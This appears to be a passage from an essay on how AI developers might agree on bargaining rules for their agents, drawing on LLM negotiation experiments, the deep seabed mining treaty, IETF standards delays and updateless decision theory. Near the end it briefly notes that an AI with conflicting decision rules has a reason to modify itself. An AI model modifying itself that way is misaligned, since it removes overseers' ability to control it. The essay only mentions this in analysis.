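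A veil also probably does not affect a language model in the same way as a person. The agents had no income to lose, and their training had exposed them to the views of people in many different positions, which is why *Justice After Identity* (2026) describes such models as an inversion of Rawls's device. The agents may also have recognised the experiment, which is well known, and simply reproduced its known result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) tested whether models could work out the purpose of published simulations from the instructions alone. Only 17% of the simulations of strategic interaction and social dilemmas kept their purpose hidden.

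Language models agree much less readily when they start from opposing positions. In *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), simulated juries with opposing initial votes failed to reach a verdict in 17 of 18 runs because the agents kept their initial views. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) reports that, in cases of conflict, groups passed a change 15 of 24 times under majority rule but only twice under unanimity. If developers train their agents to favour different rules, the agents may be equally hard to persuade. This supports Torges's view that developers should agree on a common rule before training, while they can still change what their agents will favour.

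## Deep seabed mining: a treaty regime reopened once positions were known

The governments that made rules for mining the deep seabed had decades to learn their positions and expected large sums of money to depend on the result, whereas participants in DeepMind's experiments learned their positions within minutes and lost nothing by keeping to their principle.

Lumps of metal ore called manganese nodules lie on the ocean floor, several kilometres down. In November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed international control of the seabed outside national territory before anyone could mine it. His speech, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1515th Meeting* (1967), relied on estimates by John Mero, who had written a book on the sea's minerals. Mero calculated that nodules in the Pacific held enough copper for 6,000 years and enough nickel for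 150,000, at 1960 rates of world use. Mining and processing a ton would cost about $28.50, and the metals would sell for $40 to $100. Pardo concluded that mining was imminent and that, without international rules, "less than a handful of nations" would take most of the world's resources.

Others thought it was too soon. Pardo quoted an American congressman who objected that new legal barriers would deter investors before anyone had developed the resources. It was also uncertain how many countries would be able to mine. Pardo cited an expert named Craven, who rejected the common view that only a few could afford it and expected cheap underwater vehicles within a decade.

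### A principle that nobody voted against

In December 1969 the UN General Assembly's First Committee approved a call for states and companies to keep out of the deep seabed until an international regime existed (United Nations, *First Committee Adopts Four Draft Resolutions on Peaceful Uses of the Sea-Bed*, 1969). The full Assembly backed the call by 62 votes to 28, with 28 abstentions.

General principles met much less resistance. On 17 December 1970, the UN General Assembly adopted its *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970) by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, according to its voting summary. The states declared the deep seabed and its resources "the common heritage of mankind". No state could claim any part of it, and mining was to benefit everybody, particularly developing countries. States would settle in a later treaty who could mine, what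 miners would pay and how an international body would make decisions. They had also not yet agreed where the common area began.

Three weeks before the vote, Senator Claiborne Pell, speaking for the American delegation, said that companies might start to recover nodules as early as 1973, but that nobody knew how valuable the resources were or what mining them would cost (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1774th Meeting*, 1970). He had a fair idea of who would be able to mine, though, and warned that if governments delayed, "a few technologically advanced States will be wealthier". The veil of uncertainty therefore hid the value of the resources much better than it hid who was likely to benefit.

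The unopposed vote supports Torges's argument less than it appears to, because vague wording probably helped the measure pass as much as ignorance did. One government could expect to license its own companies while another expected an international body to do all the mining, and both could vote for a common heritage. Even so, Norway's delegate told the same meeting that states had spent three years trying every possible compromise.

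States were less willing to share where they already knew their position, and every government knew how much coastline it had. Pell feared that growing coastal claims would take the most accessible wealth out of the common area, and this largely happened. The 1982 treaty gave coastal states the seabed resources within 200 nautical miles of their shores, and further out in some places. These resources included nearly all the known offshore oil. The remaining common area was mostly deep seabed of unknown value.

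### From the principle to a treaty

Pell had wanted a conference to take final decisions by early 1973. The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea did not open until December of that year and lasted until 1982. Meanwhile, companies from North America, Western Europe and Japan formed four mining consortia, one of which raised about 800 tonnes of nodules from the Pacific in a 1978 trial. Developing countries had nothing comparable. A United Nations conference document acknowledged that the distribution of technology was "neither equitable" nor entirely within the control of the planned international authority.

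| Date | Stage | Years since the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | States agree on the common heritage principle | 0 |
| 1974–77 | Companies from industrial countries form four mining consortia | 4–7 |
| 1980 | The United States passes a law to license its own miners | 10 |
| 1982 | The conference adopts the treaty, and the United States votes against it | 12 |
| 1994 | States rewrite the treaty's mining rules | 24 |
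| 2026 | A company applies under revised American rules to mine the common area | 56 |

The asymmetry was thus clear at least five years before the treaty was ready. States knew little about the stakes when they agreed on the principle, but by the time they negotiated the costly obligations, they knew fairly well who would have to meet them.

### What Part XI required

Developing countries had a large majority at the conference, and many wanted an international company to do all the mining. Industrial countries wanted an international authority to license private firms. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, offered to help finance the international company if private firms also had guaranteed access. Part XI, the section of the Law of the Sea Convention on the deep seabed, combined the two systems. The International Seabed Authority would license miners, and its own mining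 company, the Enterprise, would work alongside them.

The conference divided the sites using a version of "I cut, you choose". An applicant had to propose an area large enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The Authority then reserved one half for the Enterprise or developing countries and left the other to the applicant. The applicant had surveyed the seabed and the Authority had not, but the applicant had a reason to divide the area evenly because it did not know which half it would get. A rule can keep a party ignorant of its position in a particular transaction long after everyone has learned who is stronger overall. Developers could use the same method when one agent knows more than another about the goods the two agents are dividing.

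Other obligations fell mainly on the states with mining companies. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable technology on the open market, miners had to sell it theirs on fair commercial terms. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine through interest-free loans and loan guarantees, with the richest contributing the most.

Part XI also limited production, to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Pardo had warned in 1967 that unrestricted mining would hold down prices. Mero estimated that a seabed operation large enough to supply all the nickel the United States used would also produce twice the cobalt it used. Canada, which exported nickel, and Zaire, which exported cobalt, also knew which rules would favour them. For the first twenty years of mining, all seabed mines together could supply no more than the growth in world nickel demand over the five years before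 mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that. If demand grew by 3% a year, a new calculation shows that the mines could supply about a quarter of the world's nickel in their tenth year. The limit would therefore have left room for a large industry, but the Authority would have decided who could produce.

States agreed on fees although nobody knew how profitable mining would be. A miner could pay either a charge of 5% of the value of its metal at first and 12% later, or a smaller charge plus a share of its profits. Under the second option, payments fell if mining did badly, so states could agree on the formula without agreeing on a forecast. Sebenius (1984), in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea*, analyses this financial bargain and its rejection by the United States.

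Ronald Reagan's government objected to the production limits, the compulsory sale of technology and the voting rules. It also objected that a review conference held after 15 years of mining could lead to amendments that bound states without their consent. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against it, while Britain and West Germany, whose companies belonged to the consortia, abstained. More states supported the treaty than had supported the declaration, but several of the states best able to mine did not support it.

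### What changed in 1994

States reopened Part XI in informal talks from 1990 to 1994. By November 1993, 60 countries had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Nearly all were developing countries, and they faced paying for an Authority that most industrial countries had not joined. On 28 July 1994 the UN General Assembly (1994) adopted an agreement that changed how Part XI would operate.

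| Subject | Part XI in 1982 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the seabed | Common heritage, closed to national claims | Unchanged |
| Licences | Issued by the Authority | Unchanged |
| Reserved sites | One half of each proposed area | Kept |
| Technology | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise if it cannot buy elsewhere | No compulsory sale |
| Production | Limit tied to nickel demand | No limit; ordinary trade rules apply |
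| The Enterprise | Members finance its first mine | Begins with joint ventures; members need not finance a mine |
| Review conference | Could lead to amendments binding every member | These provisions no longer apply |
| Decisions of the Authority's council | No separate vetoes for groups of states | Major consumers, major investors and other groups can each block a decision |

The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the Implementation of Part XI of the UNCLOS* (1994) requires the International Seabed Authority to develop the seabed "in accordance with sound commercial principles". Of the changes Ecolex summarises, removing the review conference's special powers did most to protect a minority. Countries with mines on land lost the limit on seabed production but could receive economic assistance if seabed mining hurt them.

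The revision kept the common heritage principle and the Authority, and removed most of what the mining states had objected to. Germany joined in 1994, France and Japan in 1996, and Britain in 1997. The United States had pressed hardest for the concessions, and Bill Clinton's government signed the agreement, but the country has not joined because the Senate has never approved the Convention.

### Reaching an agreement and keeping it

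Ignorance directly helps parties reach an agreement, but not keep it. To reach one, each party must prefer it to having none, given what it knows at the time. For the agreement to last, each must still prefer it after learning its own position and alternatives.

In an example with invented figures, five states can gain 100 from the seabed by cooperating. One of them will turn out to have the mining technology, and each is equally likely to be that state. If they share equally, each gets 20. Without an agreement, the capable state mines alone and keeps only 60 after legal disputes and other costs, while the rest get nothing. Before anyone knows which state is capable, each can expect an average of 12 without an agreement, so all five prefer to share equally. Once the capable state knows its position, it can get 60 by leaving but only 20 by sharing equally. The others can still keep it in the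 agreement by offering it slightly more than 60, which leaves each of them almost 10.

An agreement can still have value even if it is later renegotiated in this way. The original agreement gave the other states a place to bargain and avoided the losses of a dispute. But they kept only about half of what they had expected, and a state that foresees this will value an early promise of equal shares less.

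Part XI differs from the example because the United States never accepted the obligations it later wanted to change. When it refused in 1982, it was failing to reach an agreement. It still had the principle it had supported in 1970 to keep, but the declaration was not a binding treaty. Britain, Germany and other industrial countries also bargained before they joined. The case therefore shows that knowing their positions can prevent parties from turning a principle into detailed rules, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would have broken such rules had they accepted them in 1970.

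### Could ideology or metal prices explain the revision?

States' positions are a good explanation for which clauses changed. Compulsory technology sales burdened only states whose companies had the technology, and production limits burdened those that planned to mine. The cut-and-choose rule, which survived, also burdens miners because they must survey two sites to get one, but it guarantees them a site.

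Countries' technological positions explain the timing of the reopening less well. Kissinger offered to finance the Enterprise after the consortia had begun to form, and Jimmy Carter's negotiators had accepted much of the draft treaty by 1980. Reagan reversed course although the United States' technological position had barely changed. France and Japan also had mining ventures, yet both signed the Convention. A government's views on international bodies and private enterprise must therefore have mattered too. On the other side of the negotiations, many developing and formerly communist countries had moved towards free markets by the 1990s. In the preamble to the 1994 agreement, the parties cited "political and economic changes, including market-oriented approaches" as affecting Part XI (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 1994).

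But before Reagan took office, Carter had signed the 1980 law that let the United States license its own miners while the treaty talks continued. His government was sympathetic to the treaty but still wanted an alternative once American companies were preparing to mine.

Metal prices fell in the early 1980s, and the companies lost much of their interest in seabed mining. If the seabed in the example yields only 50 and mining on its own still costs the capable state 40, that state gets 10 whether it leaves or takes an equal share. Low prices should then give it less reason to leave. But the Enterprise would have needed loans even if its mine lost money, so a poor market made the obligation to lend to it harder to justify. Poorer countries also gave up less by conceding when the expected revenue was small. Falling prices can therefore help explain why those countries gave way in 1994, but not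 why the industrial countries had objected to compulsory technology sales.

These causes probably worked together. Known positions determined what the states capable of mining wanted removed from the treaty, while ideology and low prices made the other states more willing to agree. We cannot tell from a single case how much of the revision would have happened without either.

### Mining outside the regime

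By 2026 nobody had mined the deep seabed commercially. In June 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru invoked a clause of the 1994 agreement that gave the International Seabed Authority two years to complete its mining regulations. The deadline passed, and negotiations were still under way in 2026, according to Berman, Owley and Broad (2026). They argue that international law requires a moratorium until scientists understand the environmental effects better. Waiting for that knowledge would also give states more time to learn who is likely to profit.

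The United States has meanwhile returned to its 1980 law. In April 2025 Donald Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining, including in international waters. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) describes what followed. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the law, let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The next day the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed. Three other companies have applied for exploration licences.

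Part of the area overlaps with areas that The Metals Company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga may explore under contracts with the Authority. The company therefore takes part in the common regime and may also be able to bypass it. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reports that the company expects NOAA to decide by mid-December 2026. Environmental groups sued in September, and the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) accuses NOAA of withholding documents that the public should have been able to review.

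Sources disagree on whether this breaks an agreement. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Can Mine the Deep Seabed Without Joining the U.N. Convention* defends the long-standing American position that a treaty cannot take away the mining rights of a state that has not joined it. Legal 500 considers unilateral mining a threat to the Authority's exclusive jurisdiction and arguably a violation of customary international law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed. The first American exploration leases, which *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports from November, do not raise this problem because they cover federal waters.

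Completing the Authority's regulations may not keep the regime together. The Kleinman Center's *Seabed Mining and the Fracturing of Ocean Governance* argues that legal certainty could attract investment, make mining profitable and start the race that the rules were meant to prevent. As in Forethought's model, the stronger side would then have more to gain by defecting.

The American law was meant to be temporary, yet it gave the United States a ready alternative to the treaty more than forty years later. AI developers who agree on a common rule could likewise keep private bargaining systems in reserve and switch to them once they know they are ahead. An early agreement would be harder to abandon if the developers made their agents depend on the shared system to reach customers, because any developer that left would then lose business.

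## Internet standards: how commercial stakes slowed agreement between 1993 and 2003

The seabed negotiations happened only once, so no one can test whether higher metal prices or a different American president would have changed the result. Internet standards allow a better comparison, because hundreds of committees worked under the same procedure while companies' interest in the results grew. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the standards that let computers on different networks exchange data. Weyrauch and Winzen's *Internet Fragmentation, Political Structuring, and Organizational Concentration in Transnational Engineering Networks* compares this work to the concert game, because every company benefits from a common standard but the one whose preferred version wins benefits most.

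### How engineers agree without voting

Twenty-one people attended the IETF's first meeting in 1986, and by 2001 its meetings regularly drew more than 2,000, as the economist Timothy Simcoe notes in *Delay and de jure standardization* (2006). The early participants were mostly academic and government researchers, and American policy prohibited commercial use of the internet before 1991. The private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001.

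Under Bradner's *Working Group Guidelines* (1998), people take part in working groups as individual engineers, not as representatives of their employers. But their employers may already sell products that depend on a particular design. Microsoft and AOL, for example, both submitted proposals to a committee on instant messaging while competing for that market.

Anyone can submit a draft to one of these committees, known as working groups. The engineers revise it, mostly by email, and it expires after six months without a revision. The chair decides, without a vote, whether the group has reached "rough consensus", which requires much more than a bare majority. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, advises chairs to ask who cannot live with a proposal, and to check that the group has answered every technical objection. Participants sometimes hum for or against an option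 to show the chair where to start the discussion. Once the group agrees, a board of senior engineers reviews the draft and invites comments from the whole organisation before publication.

A determined objector can use this procedure to delay a decision. *Making Decisions in IETF Working Groups* (Nottingham and Resnick, 2026), a draft revision of the rules, warns that somebody who objects strategically "can stall a group indefinitely".

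The IETF also discourages "horse-trading", a common way to win over an objector, in which two members each drop their objection to the other's proposal. Resnick rejects it because the technical problems behind both objections then remain in the standard.

### When a committee waits too long

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) models how a standards committee bargains and then tests the model on the records of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF).

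The committee has *k* + 1 members, each with its own technology. In every round each member pays a cost *c* to take part and may improve its technology. The member with the best technology, of quality *q*, proposes it as the standard and can offer each of the others a concession *b*, such as a cheap patent licence. Everybody must accept. If they do, the payoffs are:

- for the proposer, π(*q*, 1; ω) − *kb*
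- for each other member, π(*q*, 0; ω) + γ*b*

All members gain from a higher-quality standard. ω measures the private benefit of winning, for instance from royalties or from not having to redesign a product. If ω is zero, the winner and the losers do equally well. γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of what one side gives up in a concession that reaches the recipient as value. Concessions lose value when a technical compromise makes the standard clumsier or a licence is expensive to negotiate. Fear of antitrust lawsuits discourages companies from paying each other instead.

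Members reject any offer worth less to them than another round of talks. If another round is worth *V*, and β is the discount for waiting, the proposer has to offer each opponent

*b* = (β*V* − π(*q*, 0; ω)) / γ

whenever this is positive. The proposer will do so only if it also keeps at least β*V* for itself. A low γ therefore makes the same compensation more expensive.

In an invented example, two companies would each gain 50 from the current proposal, and the one that proposed it would gain a further 20. Waiting for another round is worth 58 to each. Agreeing now is better for the two together, since it yields 120 in total against 116 from waiting, but the company that didn't make the proposal needs 8 more to accept. If concessions keep their full value, the proposer gives up 8 and keeps 62. If concessions lose half their value, the proposer must give up 16 and would keep only 54, so it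 prefers to wait. If the 120 had been divided equally from the start, each company would have received 60 and accepted without a concession.

Some delay is worthwhile because the technology improves in the meantime. Simcoe proves that a committee waits longer than is best for its members as a whole only when members disagree over how to divide the gains (ω > 0) and concessions are costly (γ < 1).

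A new calculation shows how large the effect can be. Two patient members each pay 8 per round, and the best proposal in any round is equally likely to have any quality from 0 to 100. They do best to accept a proposal of quality *q*\* or higher, where the expected improvement from another round just equals its cost:

(100 − *q*\*)² / 200 = 8, so *q*\* = 60

They then have a 40% chance of agreeing in each round and need 2.5 rounds on average. If concessions are worthless, the losing member also takes into account its even chance of winning the private benefit next time:

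(100 − *q*\*)² / 200 + (ω / 2) × (100 − *q*\*) / 100 = 8

When ω is 40, the loser refuses anything below 75. The table gives the average number of rounds.

| Private benefit of winning (ω) | Concessions keep their full value | Half the value is lost | Concessions are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 |

In the slowest case, the standard's average quality rises from 80 to 88. But the delay from the extra rounds outweighs this improvement, so each member's expected payoff falls from 80 to about 75.

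Before the first round, both members would therefore gain by promising to accept the first proposal of quality 60 or more. Neither knows who will make it, so they have no reason to disagree, which is the situation Torges hopes developers can use. The promise is harder to keep once a rival makes a proposal of quality 60, because accepting it is worth 60 to the other member, while another round under the same promise would be worth 80.

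### Quick agreement when one party dominates

Simcoe assumes that the members are roughly equal. In a footnote, he remarks, without testing it, that very large asymmetries will presumably bring quick agreement in favour of the party with better technology, more resources or stronger incentives.

In the same example, suppose both members know that one of them will always have the better proposal, the private benefit is 40 and concessions are worthless. The weaker member can't win by waiting, so it accepts any proposal of quality 60 or higher, and they agree after 2.5 rounds on average instead of 4. The dominant member's expected payoff is 100 and the weaker member's is 60, compared with about 75 each if they were equals. The weaker member is therefore worse off, even though their combined payoff rises from 151 to 160.

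Torges reached a similar conclusion about developers when one is clearly ahead. The example also complicates his case for agreeing before developers know their future positions, since evenly matched parties hold out because they don't know who will win the next round. That uncertainty helps them if they settle a rule in advance, but it can prolong the dispute if they wait to see whose proposal is being considered.

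The IETF's later history does not show whether dominance by a few companies speeds up agreement. Weyrauch and Winzen find that six companies supplied over 35% of its document authors in 2018, compared with about a quarter in the early 1990s, but those six included Cisco, Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson, which could still block one another.

### Measuring the slowdown

Complicated technologies take longer to standardise and may also attract more companies, so a simple comparison between committees could mislead. Simcoe therefore compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing as standards, which describe experiments or give background information. These documents go through the same review, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to obstruct them because nobody has to build products to match.

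He measured commercial participation by the share of email domains on a group's mailing list that were private-sector, mainly .com or .net. He calls this the "suit-to-beard" ratio and measured it in the year before each draft was submitted.

The data cover 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups, submitted between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. Of these, 1,053 became standards, after an average of 774 days. Another 553 were published without endorsement, after an average of 595 days. Most of the rest expired.

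The basic statistical model is

*T* = α*I* + δ*D* + τ(*D* × *I*) + other factors

*T* is the number of days from the first draft to the last, *D* is commercial participation in percentage points, and *I* is 1 for a standard and 0 for any other document. The coefficient δ measures how *T* changes for other documents as commercial participation rises, and τ is the additional change for standards, which Simcoe attributes to conflict over who benefits.

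The main estimate of τ is 7.8 days per percentage point, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 12. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points, which implies about 234 extra days, or almost eight months.

However, in the same estimate, ordinary documents took 3.3 fewer days with each point of commercial participation, so standards slowed by only 4.5 days per point. When Simcoe analysed standards alone, he found a slowdown of 4.2 days per point, or about four months over the whole rise in commercial participation. The eight-month figure is right only if standards would otherwise have sped up as ordinary documents did.

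Other causes also slowed the IETF. The time to finish a standard rose by 49 days a year over the period, and the time to finish other documents rose by 31 days a year. Conflict between companies cannot easily explain the part of the slowdown that both kinds of document shared.

### How well the result holds up

Simcoe tried several other methods. The last column of the table gives the extra delay for standards with an author from a university or non-profit.

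| Method | Extra days per percentage point (standard error) | Extra days for academic and non-profit authors |
|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 (1.9) | 156 |
| Only closely matched documents | 6.8 (1.9) | 154 |
| Comparison within each working group | 5.4 (2.1) | 92, not significant |
| Allowing for documents that changed category | 12.3 (5.9) | 264, not significant |
| Standards alone | 4.2 (1.5) | 87 |

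Authors who meet fierce opposition can give up on a standard and publish the draft as an experiment, so the comparison counts some contested drafts as ordinary documents. To allow for these changes of category, Simcoe estimated what authors had originally intended from words such as "must" and "shall", which have a formal meaning in IETF standards. This produced a larger estimate, which suggests that the main one may be too low, but the larger estimate is imprecise. Drafts full of such words may also take longer because they are more detailed.

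The result held when he counted revisions instead of days, allowed for the influence of large companies and used the previous year's commercial participation. In a stricter check, he averaged the data by year and let each working group have its own typical speed for standards and for other documents. The estimate then fell to 3.7 days and was no longer statistically significant. A measure based on companies' patents also showed no clear effect in the main comparison, though it was a crude guide to which patents mattered.

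Simcoe reports that standards with academic or non-profit authors were delayed by 3 to 6 months. He suggests that these authors find it harder to make concessions. A large company may take part in many committees and can offer a patent licence or support on another standard, while a university researcher usually works on one or two and has little to trade. This fits the model's prediction that difficult concessions cause delay, but the delay could also arise because these authors are less willing to compromise. The model also predicts that commercial participation will slow their standards more than others. Simcoe found some evidence of this for non-profit authors and none for academics.

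If his explanation is right, AI developers will agree faster when they can trade across several issues. One developer could accept an equal split of gains in return for a shorter time limit on offers. A small developer with a single product would have less to trade.

### Closer to the product

Internet standards form layers. The lower ones carry data between networks, and the upper ones serve applications such as messaging. Using the ordinary documents as a comparison, Simcoe estimated that each percentage point of commercial participation added 7.5 days to application standards and 11.7 days to transport standards, which manage the connections between programs. He could not distinguish the estimates for the layer that handles addresses (1.6 days) and for routing (6.0 days) from zero.

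He argues that the pattern arose because engineers had settled the basic protocols before many companies arrived. Later innovation therefore took place mainly in the upper layers, where a new standard could threaten an existing product. The routing estimate is too imprecise to support a strict ranking of the layers. But the estimated effect of commercial participation also grew over time, from about zero for drafts submitted in 1993 and 1994 to 12 days per point for the most recent drafts.

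The trend towards slower standards reversed briefly in the late 1990s. Standards submitted in 1998 took 488 days on average, compared with 652 for other documents. A former member of the IETF's review board suggested to Simcoe that network operators urgently needed some of those standards to expand. If so, companies with a lot at stake can still agree quickly when waiting would hurt them all, as Torges expects of developers who fear a destructive conflict.

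### Commercial stakes and knowledge of one's position

Simcoe measured commercial stakes, not how much companies knew about which standard would favour them. A company can have billions at stake without knowing this, and a university laboratory may know exactly which design it prefers even though it would earn nothing from it.

At the IETF, companies' stakes probably rose together with their knowledge of which standards would favour them. Simcoe expects conflict to grow as a technology approaches the market, because companies then have to commit to a design. Once a company has committed, it has more to lose and knows which standards would force it to start again. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need to compare committees with equally large stakes, including some where the companies had not yet chosen their designs.

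The study therefore supports agreeing early, but only partly for the reason Torges gives. Simcoe thinks the internet succeeded as a platform partly because engineers developed many of its key protocols before rapid commercialisation. They may have agreed easily because they could not tell whom a protocol would favour, or because none of them stood to make much money. AI developers can still be unsure whom a rule will favour, but their stakes are already high because the companies behind current agent protocols sell agents. If low stakes were the main reason engineers agreed easily at the IETF, this uncertainty will help AI developers less than the early internet's record suggests.

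Delay is also an incomplete measure of disagreement. Of the 2,601 drafts, 933 expired, and IETF participants told Simcoe that these were often failed standards. He could not observe how many failed because companies disagreed. Delay is not always harmful, either. Standards that took longer received more citations in later work, though the same was not true of other documents. The committees may have used the extra time to improve those standards, or important standards may attract both more argument and more citations.

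Internet standards are largely self-enforcing, as Torges expects of agreements in coordination games. Simcoe could therefore study how parties reach agreement without also studying whether they comply. Rules for dividing gains are harder to make self-enforcing, because an agent can use the same message format as everyone else and still refuse an equal split.

In *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, Farrell and Simcoe consider shortening disputes by giving a neutral party the power to break deadlocks. In their model, members cannot pay each other and try to outlast their opponents. Choosing a proposal at random straight away is sometimes better than letting this contest run, and a neutral party can improve on both, even if it does not know which proposal is best. AI developers could appoint a neutral party while they are still unsure whose proposals it will judge, because each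 will later want somebody sympathetic to its own.

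## Agents that keep a bargain they would have made in ignorance

Unlike most internet standards, a rule for dividing gains can give the party that is ahead a reason to leave. Some decision theorists propose updateless agents, which would stay because they keep to the policy that looked best before they knew their position. If the idea works, developers have less need to agree on rules early, because their agents could bargain at any time as if they didn't know their position.

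### A coin that has already landed

The idea grew out of Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a thought experiment published on the forum LessWrong. An honest being called Omega, which can predict what anyone would do, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You had never heard of this game and will never meet Omega again.

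Now that the coin has landed, paying costs you $100 and brings you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 on average, while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. A new calculation shows that paying is still the better policy as long as Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

Anyone who can sign a binding contract before the coin toss should do so. According to LessWrong's reference page on the puzzle, people disagree only about what to do if they did not bind themselves in advance. Developers who sign an early agreement avoid this disagreement, so updateless reasoning matters for those who missed the chance to sign.

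One of Nesov's readers suggested a more ordinary version, in which a lottery with a $10,000 prize has two tickets left at $100 each. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Several people thought you should repay him, but another pointed out that repaying him would also help preserve the friendship and encourage Bob to do you similar favours. Nesov's puzzle leaves out such reasons, so it is closer to Forethought's race between two powers than to repeated trades in machine parts.

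Philosophers have had a related dispute. In 2004, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne described agents for whom following standard decision theory leads to disaster because they cannot bind themselves, and argued that this does not count against the theory. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009) suggests rejecting that defence.

A blog post, *"Counterfactual mugging" a.k.a. "charity"* (2018), connects the puzzle to Rawls's veil of ignorance. A poor person tells a rich one that chance decided which of them would be rich. Beforehand, the poor person had resolved to give to the other if their places were reversed, provided the other would have done the same. Somebody who pays Omega has a similar reason to give to the poor person. The blogger concedes that this ignores some complications, such as whether the poor person can predict what the rich one would have done.

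### Choosing a policy instead of an action

Five months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described reasoning that might lead an AI to pay. Dai asks readers to imagine being a program that takes everything an AI remembers and perceives as input and returns the AI's decision. A predictor that simulates the program with the same input will get the same decision. The program should therefore consider the effects of its decision everywhere that decision appears, including in Omega's prediction.

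This became known as updateless decision theory. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states it compactly. A policy *f* assigns an action to every input the agent might receive, and its expected utility is

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

Here *E* is one possible course of events, M(*f*, *E*) is its probability if the agent follows *f*, and U(*E*) is its utility. The sum covers every possible *E*. The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest sum before it looks at any input. When an input *X* arrives, it takes the action *f*\*(*X*). Its observations can therefore change its action, but not the probabilities it uses to judge policies.

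An updateless agent can still learn from evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn. Its best policy is to base each prediction on the balls that remain, just as an ordinary agent would.

Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Both refuse Omega's request, though both would have favoured agreeing to it beforehand. LessWrong's page on *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this inconsistent and warns that an AI with this conflict has a reason to modify itself, which is risky. Some philosophers disagree that it is inconsistent, because an agent that foresees its own refusal never makes a plan that it later breaks. Such an agent still does worse on average than one that pays.

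### Sharing after the winner is known

Suppose a coin toss determines which of two agents controls 100 units, and each agent's utility is the square root of what it ends up with. The table gives expected utilities before the toss, depending on what each agent would do if it won.

| If A wins, it will | If B wins, it will | Expected utility for A | Expected utility for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over half | Hand over half | 7.07 | 7.07 |
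| Hand over half | Keep everything | 3.54 | 8.54 |
| Keep everything | Hand over half | 8.54 | 3.54 |
| Keep everything | Keep everything | 5 | 5 |

If both agents would share, each is sure of 50 units, which are worth √50, or 7.07. If neither would share, each has an even chance of 100 units or nothing, which is worth 5. An agent that updates on having won the toss keeps everything, because that is worth 10 and sharing is worth 7.07. An updateless winner compares the two policies as they looked before the toss and hands over 50 units if it expects that the other agent would have done the same.

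Updateless agents could reach this result even if they first met after the toss. They would not need a period of real ignorance, a signed agreement or a court.

However, the agents would need to know something about each other, because the table describes a prisoner's dilemma in which A does better by keeping everything, whatever B would have done. Sharing makes sense for A only if its own policy affects B's, for instance because B can inspect A's program. Suppose that B, if it had won, would have shared with probability *q* if A's policy were to share, and never if A's policy were to keep everything. Sharing is then worth 3.54 × (1 + *q*) to A, which exceeds the 5 from keeping everything when *q* is above 41%.

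A commenter on Dai's post considers two designers whose AIs will play a prisoner's dilemma once, without seeing each other's code, and thinks that designers who would betray each other in person should also program their AIs to betray. Commercial developers usually keep their systems secret too. They would have to reveal enough for other agents to predict how theirs would behave, which might also help a rival exploit or copy them.

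### Where the prior comes from

An updateless agent's choices depend on its prior. In *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a LessWrong user asked in July 2009 where the two probabilities of one half in Nesov's calculation come from. The answer is easy for a fair coin, but nobody can say with the same confidence what chance each AI developer had of taking the lead.

Suppose one agent's prior gives it a 90% chance of winning the 100 units. It values the race at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it will accept no fixed share below 9², or 81 units. If its counterpart believes the odds are even, it values the race at 5 and requires 25 units. Together they require 106 units, so no fixed division can satisfy both, even though both are updateless. The failure comes from their disagreement rather than the uneven odds, because if the counterpart accepted that it had only a 10% chance, it would settle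 for 1 unit, leaving 18 to divide.

The two agents could still agree that the winner will give the loser a small amount. In a new calculation, the agent with the 90% prior accepts a transfer of up to about 4.8 units. At that level, the other agent values the arrangement at about 36 units, compared with 25 for the race. The transfer gives the loser some protection against ending up with nothing, but much less than an equal split would.

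A developer could also choose the prior to suit itself. If it already leads the market when it designs an agent, it may give the agent a prior that assumes that lead. The agent would then keep a bargain that the developer's rivals would never have accepted. An ordinary agent that decides to become updateless has the same problem, because it will adopt the policy that looks best given what it knows at the time. In the coin example, it prefers an equal split only if its chance of winning is still below 71%. Timing is therefore less important once updateless agents exist, but the point at which developers build them still matters.

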